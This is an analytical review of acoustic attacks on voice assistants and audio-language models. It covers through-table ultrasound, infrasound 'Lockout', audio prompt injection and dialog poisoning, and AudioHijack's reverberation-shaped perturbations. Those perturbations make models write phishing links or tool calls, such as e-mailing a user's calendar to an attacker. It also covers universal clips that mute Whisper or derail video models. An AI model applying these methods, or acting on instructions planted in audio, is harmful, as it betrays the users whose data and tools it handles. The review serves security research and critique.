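Objects between the loudspeaker and the phone weaken ultrasound in air. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, avoided this problem by sending the ultrasound through a table, using a transmitter stuck to its underside. The vibration travels through the tabletop to a phone lying on it and passes into the air at the phone's microphone, where the same squared term turns it into speech.

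The difficulty is that a tabletop smears the signal. In a thin plate, the speed of these waves rises roughly with the square root of their frequency, so different parts of a command arrive at different times. Over a distance $L$, a component of frequency $f$ takes

$$\tau(f) = \frac{L}{v(f)},$$

and an attacker who knew the speed $v(f)$ could compensate for each delay in advance. But the speed depends on the table's material and thickness, which are hard to know exactly. The team therefore trained a speech-generating network on recordings made through various materials, so that it produces commands already distorted in the opposite way. Six microphones estimate the phone's distance from the knock it makes when its owner puts it down. About five seconds of the owner's speech supply a voice to imitate.

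The team tested six smartphones: an iPhone 12 and 13, a Samsung Galaxy S6 and S24, a Huawei Mate X6 and a Google Pixel 3. The attack's median success rates were above 89.8% for activating the voice assistant and above 82.8% for getting commands carried out. On the same phones, SurfingAttack, a 2020 attack that worked through tables without correcting for the smearing, activated the assistant at a median rate of no more than 74%. Both attacks always succeeded up to 55 centimetres, so the correction mattered only further away. The new attack's success fell to half at distances ranging from 113 centimetres on fibreboard to 158 on wood.

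Thick tables offered some protection. With the stronger of two drive signals, the success rate fell from 84% through 10 millimetres of wood to about 33% through 20 millimetres. Background noise reduced the success rate on an iPhone 13 from 100% to 82% at worst. Objects on the table had little effect, although they blocked DolphinAttack.

The attacker needs access to the furniture beforehand, somewhere to hide the equipment, and a sample of the owner's voice. The network's training data also included the same table materials as the tests, so we don't know how well it works with other materials. But the microphones in the Galaxy S24 and the Mate X6 still turned ultrasound into commands, even though both phones went on sale in 2024, seven years after DolphinAttack.

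### The Lockout attack

Infrasound needs no conversion in the microphone. A digital file can hold a 10 Hz wave as easily as a 1,000 Hz one, if the microphone and its circuits pass it on. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of how such a wave affects audio-language models. The attack, called Intermittent Low-Frequency Lockout, is untargeted and carries no command.

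The attack uses one fixed waveform between 5 and 20 Hz, which the team built from 100 recordings and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni. The team timed the bursts of infrasound using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each stretch of audio draws on earlier ones. It marked a boundary wherever these weights dropped and made each burst last the typical time between boundaries, about four or five seconds.

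The frequencies imitate the way speech changes. For each moment in the recordings, the team calculated the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by strength, and sorted it into one of $n$ levels. It then estimated the probability $Q_{jk}$ of moving from level $j$ to level $k$, and chose the most likely sequence in which no level directly follows itself:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s_1,\dots,s_K} \sum_{k=2}^{K} \log Q_{s_{k-1}s_k}, \qquad s_k \neq s_{k-1}.$$

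Each level corresponds to a frequency between 5 and 20 Hz, and the waveform moves through these frequencies without jumps in phase. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built the waveform without querying the target models, then added the same waveform to every test recording. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Omni, three other open models and two closed ones, GPT-audio-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tasks: naming the emotion in a voice, and answering questions about speech, sounds and music. "Noise" is random noise of the same strength as the infrasound.

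| Model | Emotion: clean | Noise | Lockout | Questions: clean | Noise | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47 | 12 | 8 | 73.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29 | 12 | 8 | 74.7 | 57.3 | 59.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 18 | 9 | 10 | 71.7 | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| StepAudio2 Mini | 75 | 12 | 8 | 70.0 | 60.7 | 56.3 |
| GPT-audio-mini | 9 | 2 | 0 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 40 | 17 | 12 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 58.3 |

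The headline figure, a loss of 67 percentage points, is StepAudio2 Mini's fall from 75% to 8% on recognizing emotions. Random noise lowered its score by 63 points, and since each emotion score comes from 100 clips, the two results differ by four clips. Some models also had little accuracy to lose. GPT-audio-mini scored only 9% on clean audio, while choosing at random among the eight emotions in the dataset's speech recordings would score about 12.5%.

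On the questions, the paper compares 18 combinations of model and subject. Lockout did more damage than random noise in nine, the same in five and less in four. The average difference of 1.2 points was not statistically significant, and Lockout had no significant lead over recorded natural, mechanical or human noise either. It clearly beat two older adversarial attacks, but those were built for the speech recognisers DeepSpeech and Whisper, and random noise also beat them.

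So the careful design of the waveform may contribute little. The paper argues that the design matters because, on Qwen3-Omni, the waveform did more harm than a steady low tone or an even sweep through the same band. Those are the right comparisons, but the paper reports them for only one model. The more interesting finding is that sound almost entirely below 20 Hz did about as much damage as audible noise of the same strength.

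However, that strength is unclear, because the paper sets the root-mean-square amplitude, a kind of average, to 4 without giving a unit. The unit may be steps on the scale of a 16-bit file, where the largest value is about 32,768. Android's *5.4. Audio Recording* recommends that a 90-decibel tone at 1,000 Hz produce an amplitude of 2,500 on that scale, so 4 would correspond to about 34 decibels, as faint as a quiet room. It would be surprising if random noise that weak cut StepAudio2 Mini from 75% to 12%. Many programs instead use a scale from −1 to 1. An amplitude of 4 on that scale is far beyond what a phone's converter can output, and a real recording would be badly distorted.

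### Could infrasound reach a real device?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues mixed the infrasound into the recordings by computer. They acknowledge that they did not reproduce the path from a loudspeaker through a room to a microphone, and each stage could weaken the attack.

The loudspeaker is probably the biggest obstacle. A small one moves too little air to produce strong sound at 10 Hz, and the paper does not claim that a phone or laptop could do it. It cites rotary subwoofers, which other researchers have used to generate infrasound indoors, and a compact rotary source that instruments detected from 3.8 kilometres away. An attacker would have to bring such specialised equipment close enough to the victim, so they could not hide the attack in a video played on an ordinary phone.

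Shin, Kim and colleagues (2020) note in *A Modeling and Feasibility Study of a Micro-Machined Microphone* that miniature microphones often lose sensitivity at low frequencies, for both electrical and acoustic reasons. The Lockout paper cites evidence that small microphones still respond to these frequencies. But in one of its sources, *Response Identification in the Extremely Low Frequency Region* (2011), the loudspeaker and microphone shared a tiny sealed pocket of air, so the result is weak evidence about sound crossing a room. In another, more relevant source, unmodified Samsung phones recorded explosions at around 10 and 20 Hz, though with a strong loss of sensitivity and distorted timing.

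The filters after the microphone also differ between manufacturers. Android strongly recommends, but does not require, that a phone's response from 5 to 100 Hz stay within 20 decibels of its response to mid-range sound. It does require phones to turn off noise reduction by default when recording for speech recognition. A phone that follows these rules could pass on a good deal of infrasound.

Infrasound strong enough for an attack might be close to the level people can hear. Suppose speech reaches a phone at 65 decibels and the microphone is 20 decibels less sensitive at 10 Hz. The infrasound then needs 85 decibels to be as strong as the speech in the recording. The average hearing threshold at 10 Hz is about 96 decibels, according to *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* (2025), so most people would not hear it. If the attack needs four times the amplitude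 of the speech, the infrasound must reach 97 decibels, which many people could hear. At 16 Hz the threshold is lower, about 88 decibels.

In the Lockout paper's listening test, 112 students rated how noticeable the noise in each clip was, from 1 (imperceptible) to 7. Lockout clips averaged 1.33 and clean ones 1.17, with a median of 1 for both. But the students listened through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which reproduce very little at 5 to 20 Hz. Much of the attack probably never reached their ears, so the test doesn't settle whether people would notice it. A source powerful enough to attack a device across a room might be audible. In *Temporal integration of infrasound at threshold*, Friedrich, Joost and colleagues (2023) confirm that people hear infrasound if it is loud enough, and found that they hear it at lower levels when it lasts longer.

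The test is better evidence for an attack on files. Someone tampering with a recording could add infrasound that people would not notice on ordinary equipment, and no loudspeaker would have to play it for it to reach the model. The experiment on the models tested essentially this situation. However, a single filter that cuts everything below the range of speech could remove the infrasound before the model received it.

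## How can an altered recording give a model instructions?

An attacker who has a model's weights can alter a recording to choose the words of the model's answer, whereas adding infrasound can only make answers worse. The chosen words can determine what the model does next. The victim only has to ask the model about the recording, or run an agent that fetches it. Researchers first demonstrated this on a small scale in 2023, and the first large test, using a method called AudioHijack, followed in 2026.

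### The 2023 proof of concept

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) attacked the open chatbots LLaVA, which takes images, and PandaGPT, which takes images and sound. They pointed out that a chatbot cut off from the internet is still vulnerable because its users bring in outside material. An attacker can send an audio clip by email or voice message, or post it on a website, and wait for someone to ask a chatbot about it.

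The team first tried adding the instruction to the recording as speech. This can work on models trained to follow voice commands, but it did not work on PandaGPT. Anyone playing the clip would also hear the instruction.

Next they tried to alter the sound until the audio encoder's output matched the vectors of a typed instruction. This failed because of the "modality gap". The encoder and the language model's word vectors were trained separately, and no sound produces an encoding close to that of a typed sentence. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole clip into one vector, the size the language model uses for a single text token. A successful match would also have replaced the content of the recording, so the model could no longer have answered questions about it.

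The third method worked. It ignores what the encoding looks like and optimises the reply:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(\theta(E_T(q)\,\|\,E_A(x+\delta)),\ y^*\big).$$

$q$ is the user's question, $E_T$ and $E_A$ turn text and audio into vectors, $\|$ joins them into one sequence, $\theta$ is the language model and $y^*$ is the reply the attacker wants. As before, the loss $L$ falls as $y^*$ becomes more probable. The attacker doesn't know $q$ and has to guess plausible questions. In the audio examples, the question was "Can you describe this sound?"

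The altered clip does not contain the instruction as speech, however quiet. It contains a disturbance that makes one particular reply very probable.

In one example, PandaGPT produced a phishing message in response to an altered clip. In another, the attack planted an instruction to mention Italy in later answers. The paper presents these as illustrations and gives no success rates. The team did not limit the size of the perturbation or try to hide it.

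### Why a model acts on its own first words

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Chat software also keeps the conversation and gives it to the model again with every new question. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this for what they call dialog poisoning. If the attack makes the model's first reply an instruction $w$, the answer to the user's second question $q_2$ is

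$$y_2 = \theta\big(q_1\,\|\,x+\delta\,\|\,w\,\|\,q_2\big).$$

The perturbation only has to control the model's first reply. After that, the instruction is ordinary text in the conversation, and the model may follow it as it would any other.

The team found two effective ways to word that reply. One inserts the marker that opens a user's turn, so the instruction seems to come from the user, but software may filter out such markers. The other has the model say that it will always follow the instruction. In both cases the user can read the instruction on the screen, so the attack is easy to notice.

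AudioHijack relies on the same principle. Some of its target replies are harmful in themselves, such as a false statement that the audio is empty or a link to a fraudulent website. Others affect the model's later replies, such as a promise to talk like a pirate from now on.

Replies that trigger tools can have more serious effects. An agent's software searches the model's output for tool calls, which name a tool and its settings in a fixed format, and runs them. An attacker can make the model write out a whole call that the attacker composed. The software then runs it without the model having to follow any instruction. The attacker can also make the model write only an agreement, such as "OK, search for" followed by a search term, and the opening bracket of a call. The model then has to complete the call itself to match what it just agreed to do.

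The best evidence that models act on their own words comes from a two-step task. In the target reply, the model agreed to list the user's calendar entries and e-mail them to an address the attacker chose. The e-mail's contents depended on what the calendar returned, so the attacker could not write it in advance and the model had to carry out the plan itself. The attack succeeded in 95% of trials on Ultravox, 83% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the e-mail.

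Two other models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes corrected a planted falsehood later in the conversation, so a model's first words do not completely determine what it says afterward.

### Getting a gradient through discrete tokens

Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. Their attacker can alter only the recording, does not know what the user will ask, and must not arouse the suspicion of a user who may be listening. The method minimises a sum of three losses,

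$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the target reply becomes more probable, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$ penalises unnatural sound, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ draws the model's attention to the audio, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative weight.

To reduce this sum, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the waveform $x$. In a model with discrete tokens, the waveform affects the reply through four steps,

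$$x \;\to\; e \;\to\; z \;\to\; \tilde e \;\to\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

where $e$ stands for the encoder's vectors, $z$ for the codebook entries chosen and $\tilde e$ for the vectors that the language model looks up for those entries. The gradient is the product of the slopes of these steps, and the abrupt choice of codebook entries leaves the steps into and out of $z$ without a usable slope. A common workaround skips the choice and copies the gradient straight from $\tilde e$ to $e$. That requires vectors of the same size, and in these models the sizes differ.

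AudioHijack uses Gumbel-Softmax sampling instead, which gives every codebook entry a weight. Let $\pi_{t,k} = -\|e_t - c_k\|$, so that an entry $c_k$ scores higher the closer it is to the encoder vector $e_t$. In the standard form of the method, the weight of entry $k$ among $K$ entries is

$$z_{t,k} = \frac{\exp\big((\pi_{t,k}+g_{t,k})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big((\pi_{t,j}+g_{t,j})/\tau\big)}.$$

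(The formula printed in the paper is wrong because it takes the logarithm of $\pi$, which is negative, and sums over time steps instead of codebook entries.) The random numbers $g$ make the choice vary, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The language model's input becomes the weighted sum $\tilde e_t = \sum_k z_{t,k}\Phi_k$, where $\Phi_k$ is the model's vector for entry $k$.

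Suppose a codebook has two entries, at distances 1.0 and 1.2 from the encoder vector. With $\tau = 1$ and no random numbers, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45. If the attacker changes the sound slightly and the distances become 1.05 and 1.15, the first entry is still nearest, so a real model would receive the same token. But the weights shift to about 0.525 and 0.475, so the attacker can tell that the change is moving the sound towards the second entry.

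The attack uses the mixture only to calculate gradients. When it computes the model's reply, it picks a single entry each time, as the real model would. Otherwise it might find a solution that works only with mixtures, which the model never receives in actual use.

### Working for requests the attacker has not seen

A perturbation tuned to one question often fails when the user asks another. Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's attention weights. For each token it writes, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on the user's request or the developer's instructions leaves less for the altered audio. The audio received more weight in successful attacks than in failed ones, where the unfamiliar request took weight away from it.

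The first remedy was to train the perturbation on many requests at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\ L\big(M(\hat x, c),\, r\big),$$

the average loss of the target reply $r$ when the model $M$ receives the altered recording $\hat x$ with a request $c$ from a collection $C$. In the main experiments this collection held 100 typed and spoken requests.

The second remedy acts on attention directly. The attack calculates the average share of attention that the tokens $Q$ of the reply give to the tokens $A$ of the audio, over the model's $N$ layers and the $H$ attention heads (parallel attention calculations) in each:

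$$W_d = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{l,h}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{k\in A} W^{\,l,h}_{q,k}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \max\{\kappa - W_d,\ 0\}.$$

The loss applies only while the audio's average share of attention is below the floor $\kappa$, which the team set at 0.015, or 1.5%.

They tested each remedy on Voxtral-Mini. Attacks trained on one typed and one spoken request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour, while attacks trained on many requests worked on more than 77% for every misbehaviour. The attention loss raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for attacks trained on a single pair of requests, but by only 1 to 14 points for those trained on many.

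Most of the benefit therefore came from training on varied requests. The audio's share of attention also rose during training without the attention loss, so some of the rise may result from the attack succeeding. But pushing attention towards the audio raised the success rate, which suggests that the competition is real and not just a pattern in the weights. The test covered one model, with one target reply for each misbehaviour.

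The attacker needs only a small set of training requests. The attack on Voxtral-Mini produced the intended misbehaviour more than 64% of the time with 20 training requests and more than 85% of the time with 50.

### Making the change resemble room echo

The usual attack adds a perturbation to the recording. AudioHijack instead convolves each short frame of the recording $x_k$ with a learned kernel $\delta_k$:

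$$(x_k * \delta_k)(n) = \sum_{m}\delta_k(m)\,x_k(n-m).$$

Each new sample is a weighted sum of the current and earlier samples. A room does much the same to a voice when its walls return delayed, weaker copies. The software then smooths the joins between frames and restores the original loudness. The penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}} = \|\hat x - x*\delta_0\|_2$$

keeps the result close to the recording with a natural echo, where $\delta_0$ is the measured response of a real room.

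The idea comes from *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author. Its main advantage is that a convolution can only reshape sound already in the recording, so it can't put a hiss into a silent pause the way added noise does. People may also overlook a short echo. *ClearMask* (2025), a paper on protecting voices from imitation, cites research by Haas that found people cannot distinguish reverberation that fades quickly.

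Chen and colleagues compared their echo with two kinds of added noise, one with a limit on its amplitude and the other with a penalty on its total energy. The ranges cover speech, everyday sounds and music.

| Type of change | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Predicted speech quality (PESQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with limited amplitude | 9.9–14.7 | 1.18 |
| Noise with an energy penalty | 22.2–27.2 | 2.23 |
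| Learned echo | 28.6–30.1 | 3.16 |

The comparison favours the echo because its reference copy already had the natural room echo. Comparing it with the original recording would probably have given a much lower ratio.

The team also left out perturbations hidden below the masking threshold, reasoning that simple filtering removes them. These were the best hidden in earlier attacks on speech recognition, so we can't tell from the table whether an echo is harder to notice than these are.

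### Results on thirteen open models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open audio-language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Nine use continuous features, three use discrete tokens, and Kimi-Audio uses both. The team chose ten target replies covering five kinds of misbehaviour that don't involve tools. For each combination of model and reply, they altered a 15-second recording and tested it with 100 requests they had not used to train the attack. The 13,000 trials therefore used only 130 altered recordings.

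The study measures success in two ways. The first is whether the exact target reply appears in the output, which happened in 89% to 95% of trials on average, depending on the misbehaviour. The second is whether the model misbehaved as intended, as judged by three other language models. Average success rates on this measure ranged from 84% to 94%.

Only three of the 13 models could use tools. For these, the team multiplied the share of trials in which the model called a tool, the share of those calls with correct syntax, and the share of the correctly written calls that ran with the right tool and settings. For example, the two-step calendar task on Voxtral-Mini gives $0.63 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 0.59$. Nearly all the failures on that task happened because the model didn't make the calls.

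The abstract reports average success rates of 79% to 96%. Both figures come from the tests with tools, so each is an average over three models. The 96% is for a web search where the attack wrote out the whole tool call, and the 79% is for the calendar task.

In five of six comparisons, writing out the whole call worked better than writing only an agreement. The paper attributes this to developers training models too heavily on structured output. A simpler explanation is that a written-out call leaves the model less to do, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

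SpeechGPT resisted much better than the other models. It gave the exact reply in only 23% to 57% of trials, and the misbehaviour occurred in 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook of 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the other two discrete-token models. A smaller codebook leaves the attacker fewer token sequences to choose from. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the codebook size within a single model, so something else about SpeechGPT could be responsible. Even if they are right, a coarse codebook protects the model by discarding sound, which may include sound the model needs for its ordinary work.

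The other conditions mattered less. The success rate hardly changed with the length of the request, though results varied more for spoken requests, and longer spoken requests lowered the rate slightly. Chat models choose their words partly at random, and more randomness weakened the attack. The drop was largest for tool calls, because their format leaves little room for variation. But the success rate stayed above 60% even with the randomness setting at 1.3, nearly twice Voxtral-Mini's default of 0.7.

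### Longer recordings

A short altered passage has less influence when the rest of the recording is long. To measure this, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of longer clips from earnings calls and tried to make Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, respond that it could not hear the audio.

| Length of clip (minutes) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 97% | 85% | 76% | 73% | 63% | 58% |
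| Time to build the attack (minutes) | 32 | 61 | 80 | 93 | 103 | 107 |

The decline is consistent with competition for attention, because the altered part shrinks from a quarter of the clip to a fortieth. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%, so an attacker can compensate by changing more of the recording.

The experiment stopped at ten minutes because the two graphics processors ran short of memory. The decline may continue in longer recordings, and many podcasts and meetings last an hour. The test also used one of the simplest goals, a short false statement about the audio. No one has yet tested how well an attacker could trigger a tool from a small part of a long recording.

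### Microsoft's and Mistral's services

The team then sent altered recordings to three commercial models through their programming interfaces: Microsoft's hosted Phi-4-Multimodal, and Mistral's Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small. They had made the recordings using local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, whose weights are public. Voxtral Small uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, much larger language model, with 24 billion parameters.

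| Misbehaviour | Example of what the attack made the model write | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory blindness | The audio is empty | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusal | It can't help with the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Disinformation | Scientists have proved the Earth is flat | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing | A link for claiming a gift card | 67% | 52% | 14% |
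| Persona control | It will talk like a pirate from now on | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | Agreement to a search, download or e-mail | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each misbehaviour, the team used 50 trials that had already succeeded on the local model. The percentages measure how often a working attack carried over, so an attacker's overall success rate would be somewhat lower. With 50 trials, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points.

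The results for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini show that an attack built on public weights can work on the company's hosted version, even when the attacker doesn't know exactly how the service presents tools to the model. Voxtral Small is a harder test of transfer, and attacks on it succeeded less often than on either of the other services for five of the six misbehaviours. The phishing attack worked only 14% of the time, probably because a web address has to be right in every character. Refusals are easier to transfer because they can be worded in many ways.

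The "voice agents" in these tests were models that the researchers queried directly, using tool definitions they supplied themselves. They did not attack a finished product with its own permissions, confirmation screens and filters, and they acknowledge that they did not test integrated platforms or devices.

Chen and colleagues also say that attacks don't yet transfer well between models, especially those from different families. Their method needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. They mention ChatGPT's recording mode and Google's Gemini Live as services that take in outside audio, but they did not attack either one.

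### Why "inaudible" is the wrong word

Press reports wrongly described the audio as inaudible, which made the attack sound more like the ultrasound attacks of 2017. The Independent made this error in its headline, *Inaudible background sounds in videos could be used to hack smart speakers* (2026). Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* described the audio as "completely undetectable to the human ear". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), repeated the claim.

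The sound is within the range of hearing because the learned echo reshapes the recording's own frequencies. If the recording is of speech, the change lies among the frequencies of speech. La Nación's *Así funciona AudioHijack, capaz de tomar el control de tu IA* accurately said that the attack sounds like natural room echo, but also wrongly attributed it to imperceptible frequencies.

The paper's title describes the attack as "imperceptible", which may have encouraged the mistake, but that claim is based on software measurements, not human listeners. Listening tests of other attacks give reason to be cautious about it. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners judged 82% of original recordings to be clean, but only 36% of those with a perturbation hidden by masking. In *Hearing Without Noticing*, which tested attacks played aloud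 to speech recognition systems, only 55.6% of 200 participants took the altered audio for harmless sound, although the study reports this as an improvement of more than 20% on earlier methods.

Several reports also describe a video or podcast playing in the background near a phone or smart speaker. Chen and colleagues sent their audio to the models as files, without playing it through a loudspeaker or recording it with a microphone, and they didn't test any smart speakers.

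Meng Chen, the lead author, said in an interview that Futurism quoted that half an hour is enough to prepare an attack. This agrees with the 32 minutes the paper reports for a one-minute clip on the smallest model, but the ten-minute clip took more than three times as long.

An attacker may not need to make the change inaudible, because someone who uploads a meeting recording for a summary may not listen to it first. If an agent fetches the file by itself, perhaps nobody will hear it.

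## How can altered sound spoil a model's answers about video and speech?

An attacker who wants to choose a model's exact words has to fit a recording closely to that model, but many attackers would be satisfied with a wrong or missing answer. For example, someone might want a moderation system to miss hate speech, or an assistant to misreport what happens in a video. Almost any failure is enough for such an untargeted attack, so the attacker can often prepare one sound in advance and add it to many recordings.

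### One clip that silences speech recognition

Carlini and Wagner could already make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as nothing in 2018, but they had to compute a new perturbation for each recording. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, built a single clip that works on almost any speech. Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end marker. The team looked for the clip $a$ that makes this marker as probable as possible at the very start:

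$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a}\ \prod_{j=1}^{J} P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|a\|_\infty \le 0.02 .$$

Here $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(J)}$ are training recordings, $\oplus$ joins two sounds end to end, and $y_1$ is the first token of the transcript. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities for all the recordings, a clip that works on only some of them scores badly. The bound keeps every sample within 2% of full scale.

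The finished clip lasts 0.64 seconds. The team built one for each of eight versions of Whisper and tested it by placing it before audiobook recordings the team had not used in training. Whisper then transcribed nothing for 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings, and the average transcript shrank from nearly 18 words to less than one. A random clip in the same position had no effect, so the attack depends on the clip's computed structure and not just on an unexpected burst of noise. The attack failed mainly on long recordings, and even there it removed much of the text. When it failed on one medium-sized version, the average transcript still shrank from 43 words to 25.

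Raina and colleagues point out that such a clip could hide harmful speech from automatic moderation or protect a private conversation from transcription. They expect the clip to sound like static. It plays before the speech, so the speech can mask at most the clip's last few milliseconds.

### Silencing and redirecting audio-language models

A year later, in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried the same method on audio-language models. A 0.64-second clip never silenced Qwen2-Audio, although it raised the word error rate from 5.2% to 14.1%. A 3.2-second clip silenced the model on 99.9% of recordings.

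IBM's Granite-Speech was harder to silence, depending on how it generated transcripts. The 3.2-second clip silenced it on 98.5% of recordings when it always took the most probable next token, but on 46% with beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and picks the best one at the end. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to a default setting that favours longer transcripts.

The team built the Qwen2-Audio clip using English audiobooks and a request to transcribe them, but it also silenced the model on at least 96.7% of recordings from TED talks, British television and a collection of volunteers' speech. With speech in other languages, the rate ranged from 74% for German to 98.4% for Chinese. The clip also usually worked when the request was to translate the speech or name the speaker's gender. It still silenced 97.2% of recordings when made much quieter, with its amplitude capped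 at 0.5% of full scale, or 46 decibels below it.

The team's second attack made the model do the wrong task while still answering fluently, so the failure was less obvious than an empty answer. When asked to translate English speech into French, Qwen2-Audio normally gave answers that a language detector rated 81% likely to be French, on average. With the clip, it transcribed the English instead, with a word error rate of 6.3%, almost as low as when the user asked for a transcript. The clip also overrode a request to translate into Chinese, which the team had not used when training the clip.

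A third version silenced only some speakers. One clip blocked 92.2% of recordings of women and 14.7% of recordings of men. Another blocked 85.4% of English recordings and no French ones. Someone who tested the system only with their own voice might find nothing wrong. But making a clip both selective and faint is difficult. When the team limited the clips' amplitude to 2% of full scale, the clip against English blocked only 21.6% of English recordings, though the clip against women's voices still blocked 85.4%.

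Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who can't see inside the deployed model, but they needed the model's weights to compute the clips. They left black-box attacks to later work.

### Changing only a video's soundtrack

In all these attacks, the altered sound was the model's only source for its answer. A trimodal model also has the picture, which might protect it. *SOUNDBREAK*, by Hussain and colleagues, tests this by altering the soundtrack while leaving the video and the question unchanged. Earlier work had attacked several channels at once. In *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead*, for example, Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025) attacked models that moderate short videos this way.

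Hussain and colleagues released a preprint in January 2026 and published the paper in July at ACL, a conference on language processing. The detailed figures below are from the preprint. The attack's main target was VideoLLAMA2, an open model that takes video, audio and text. The attack adds a 10-second sound (160,000 samples), which repeats under longer soundtracks. The attacker starts with a recording of ringing bells and adjusts it by gradient descent on many videos. The same sound is added to every video, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the victim will use.

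The team compared six losses, which disturb different stages of the model. The first acts on the audio encoder:

$$L_{\text{enc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E_i \cdot \tilde E_i}{\|E_i\|\,\|\tilde E_i\|} .$$

$E_i$ is the vector that the language model receives for the $i$-th stretch of the original soundtrack, and $\tilde E_i$ is the vector for the same stretch after the attack. Each term of the loss is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Reducing the loss turns the attacked vectors away from their original directions. The loss doesn't involve the question or the correct answer.

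Three other losses act on attention inside the language model. One reduces attention to the picture, one increases attention to the sound, and one pushes attention towards a random pattern. A fifth loss makes the model's internal vectors differ from those it computes for the clean soundtrack. The sixth directly lowers the probability of the correct answer. The combined attack adds all six losses with equal weight.

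The team trained these attacks on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. It then tested them on other AVQA videos, on short questions about musical performances (Music-AVQA), and on descriptions of people doing things at home (AVSD). The table shows attack success rates in percent, except in the last column, which shows the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio. A lower ratio means a stronger perturbation.

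| What the loss targets | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Ratio (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's output | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | −1.77 |
| Less attention to the picture | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | −1.02 |
| More attention to the sound | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 0.33 |
| Random attention | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 0.05 |
| Internal vectors | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 0.56 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | −11.48 |
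| All six combined | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | −6.23 |

The paper's headline figure of 96% comes from testing the combined attack on VideoLLAMA2 with the kind of video the team used to build the attack.

### What the 96% counts

Without an attack, VideoLLAMA2 answered 95.6% of the AVQA questions correctly. Under the combined attack, it answered 3.9% correctly. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, which is roughly

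$$\frac{0.956 - 0.039}{0.956} \approx 0.959 .$$

The reported figure is slightly higher, at 96.03%, possibly because a few answers changed from wrong to right and raised the measured accuracy under attack.

Counting only answers that were correct before the attack keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the attack's success rate. On the music questions, VideoLLAMA2 got 19.3% wrong with clean sound. If every wrong answer counted as a success, an attack that did nothing would score 19.3%, more than the 13.80% the combined attack achieved.

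But the success rate doesn't count wrong answers that the perturbation happens to correct. On the music questions, the combined attack spoiled about 11% of all answers ($0.138 \times 0.807$), while accuracy fell by only 5.7 percentage points, from 80.7% to 75.0%, so about 5% of answers must have changed from wrong to right. These lucky corrections offset nearly half of the damage, which suggests that the sound mostly changed answers the model was unsure of.

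On AVQA, by contrast, the model's score of 3.9% is worse than guessing unless each question has more than 25 options, so the sound did more than make the model guess. The encoder attack, which doesn't use the right answers, still left the model with 11% correct, also a very low score for multiple choice. The preprint doesn't break down the wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the model kept choosing one option or gave answers that weren't on the list.

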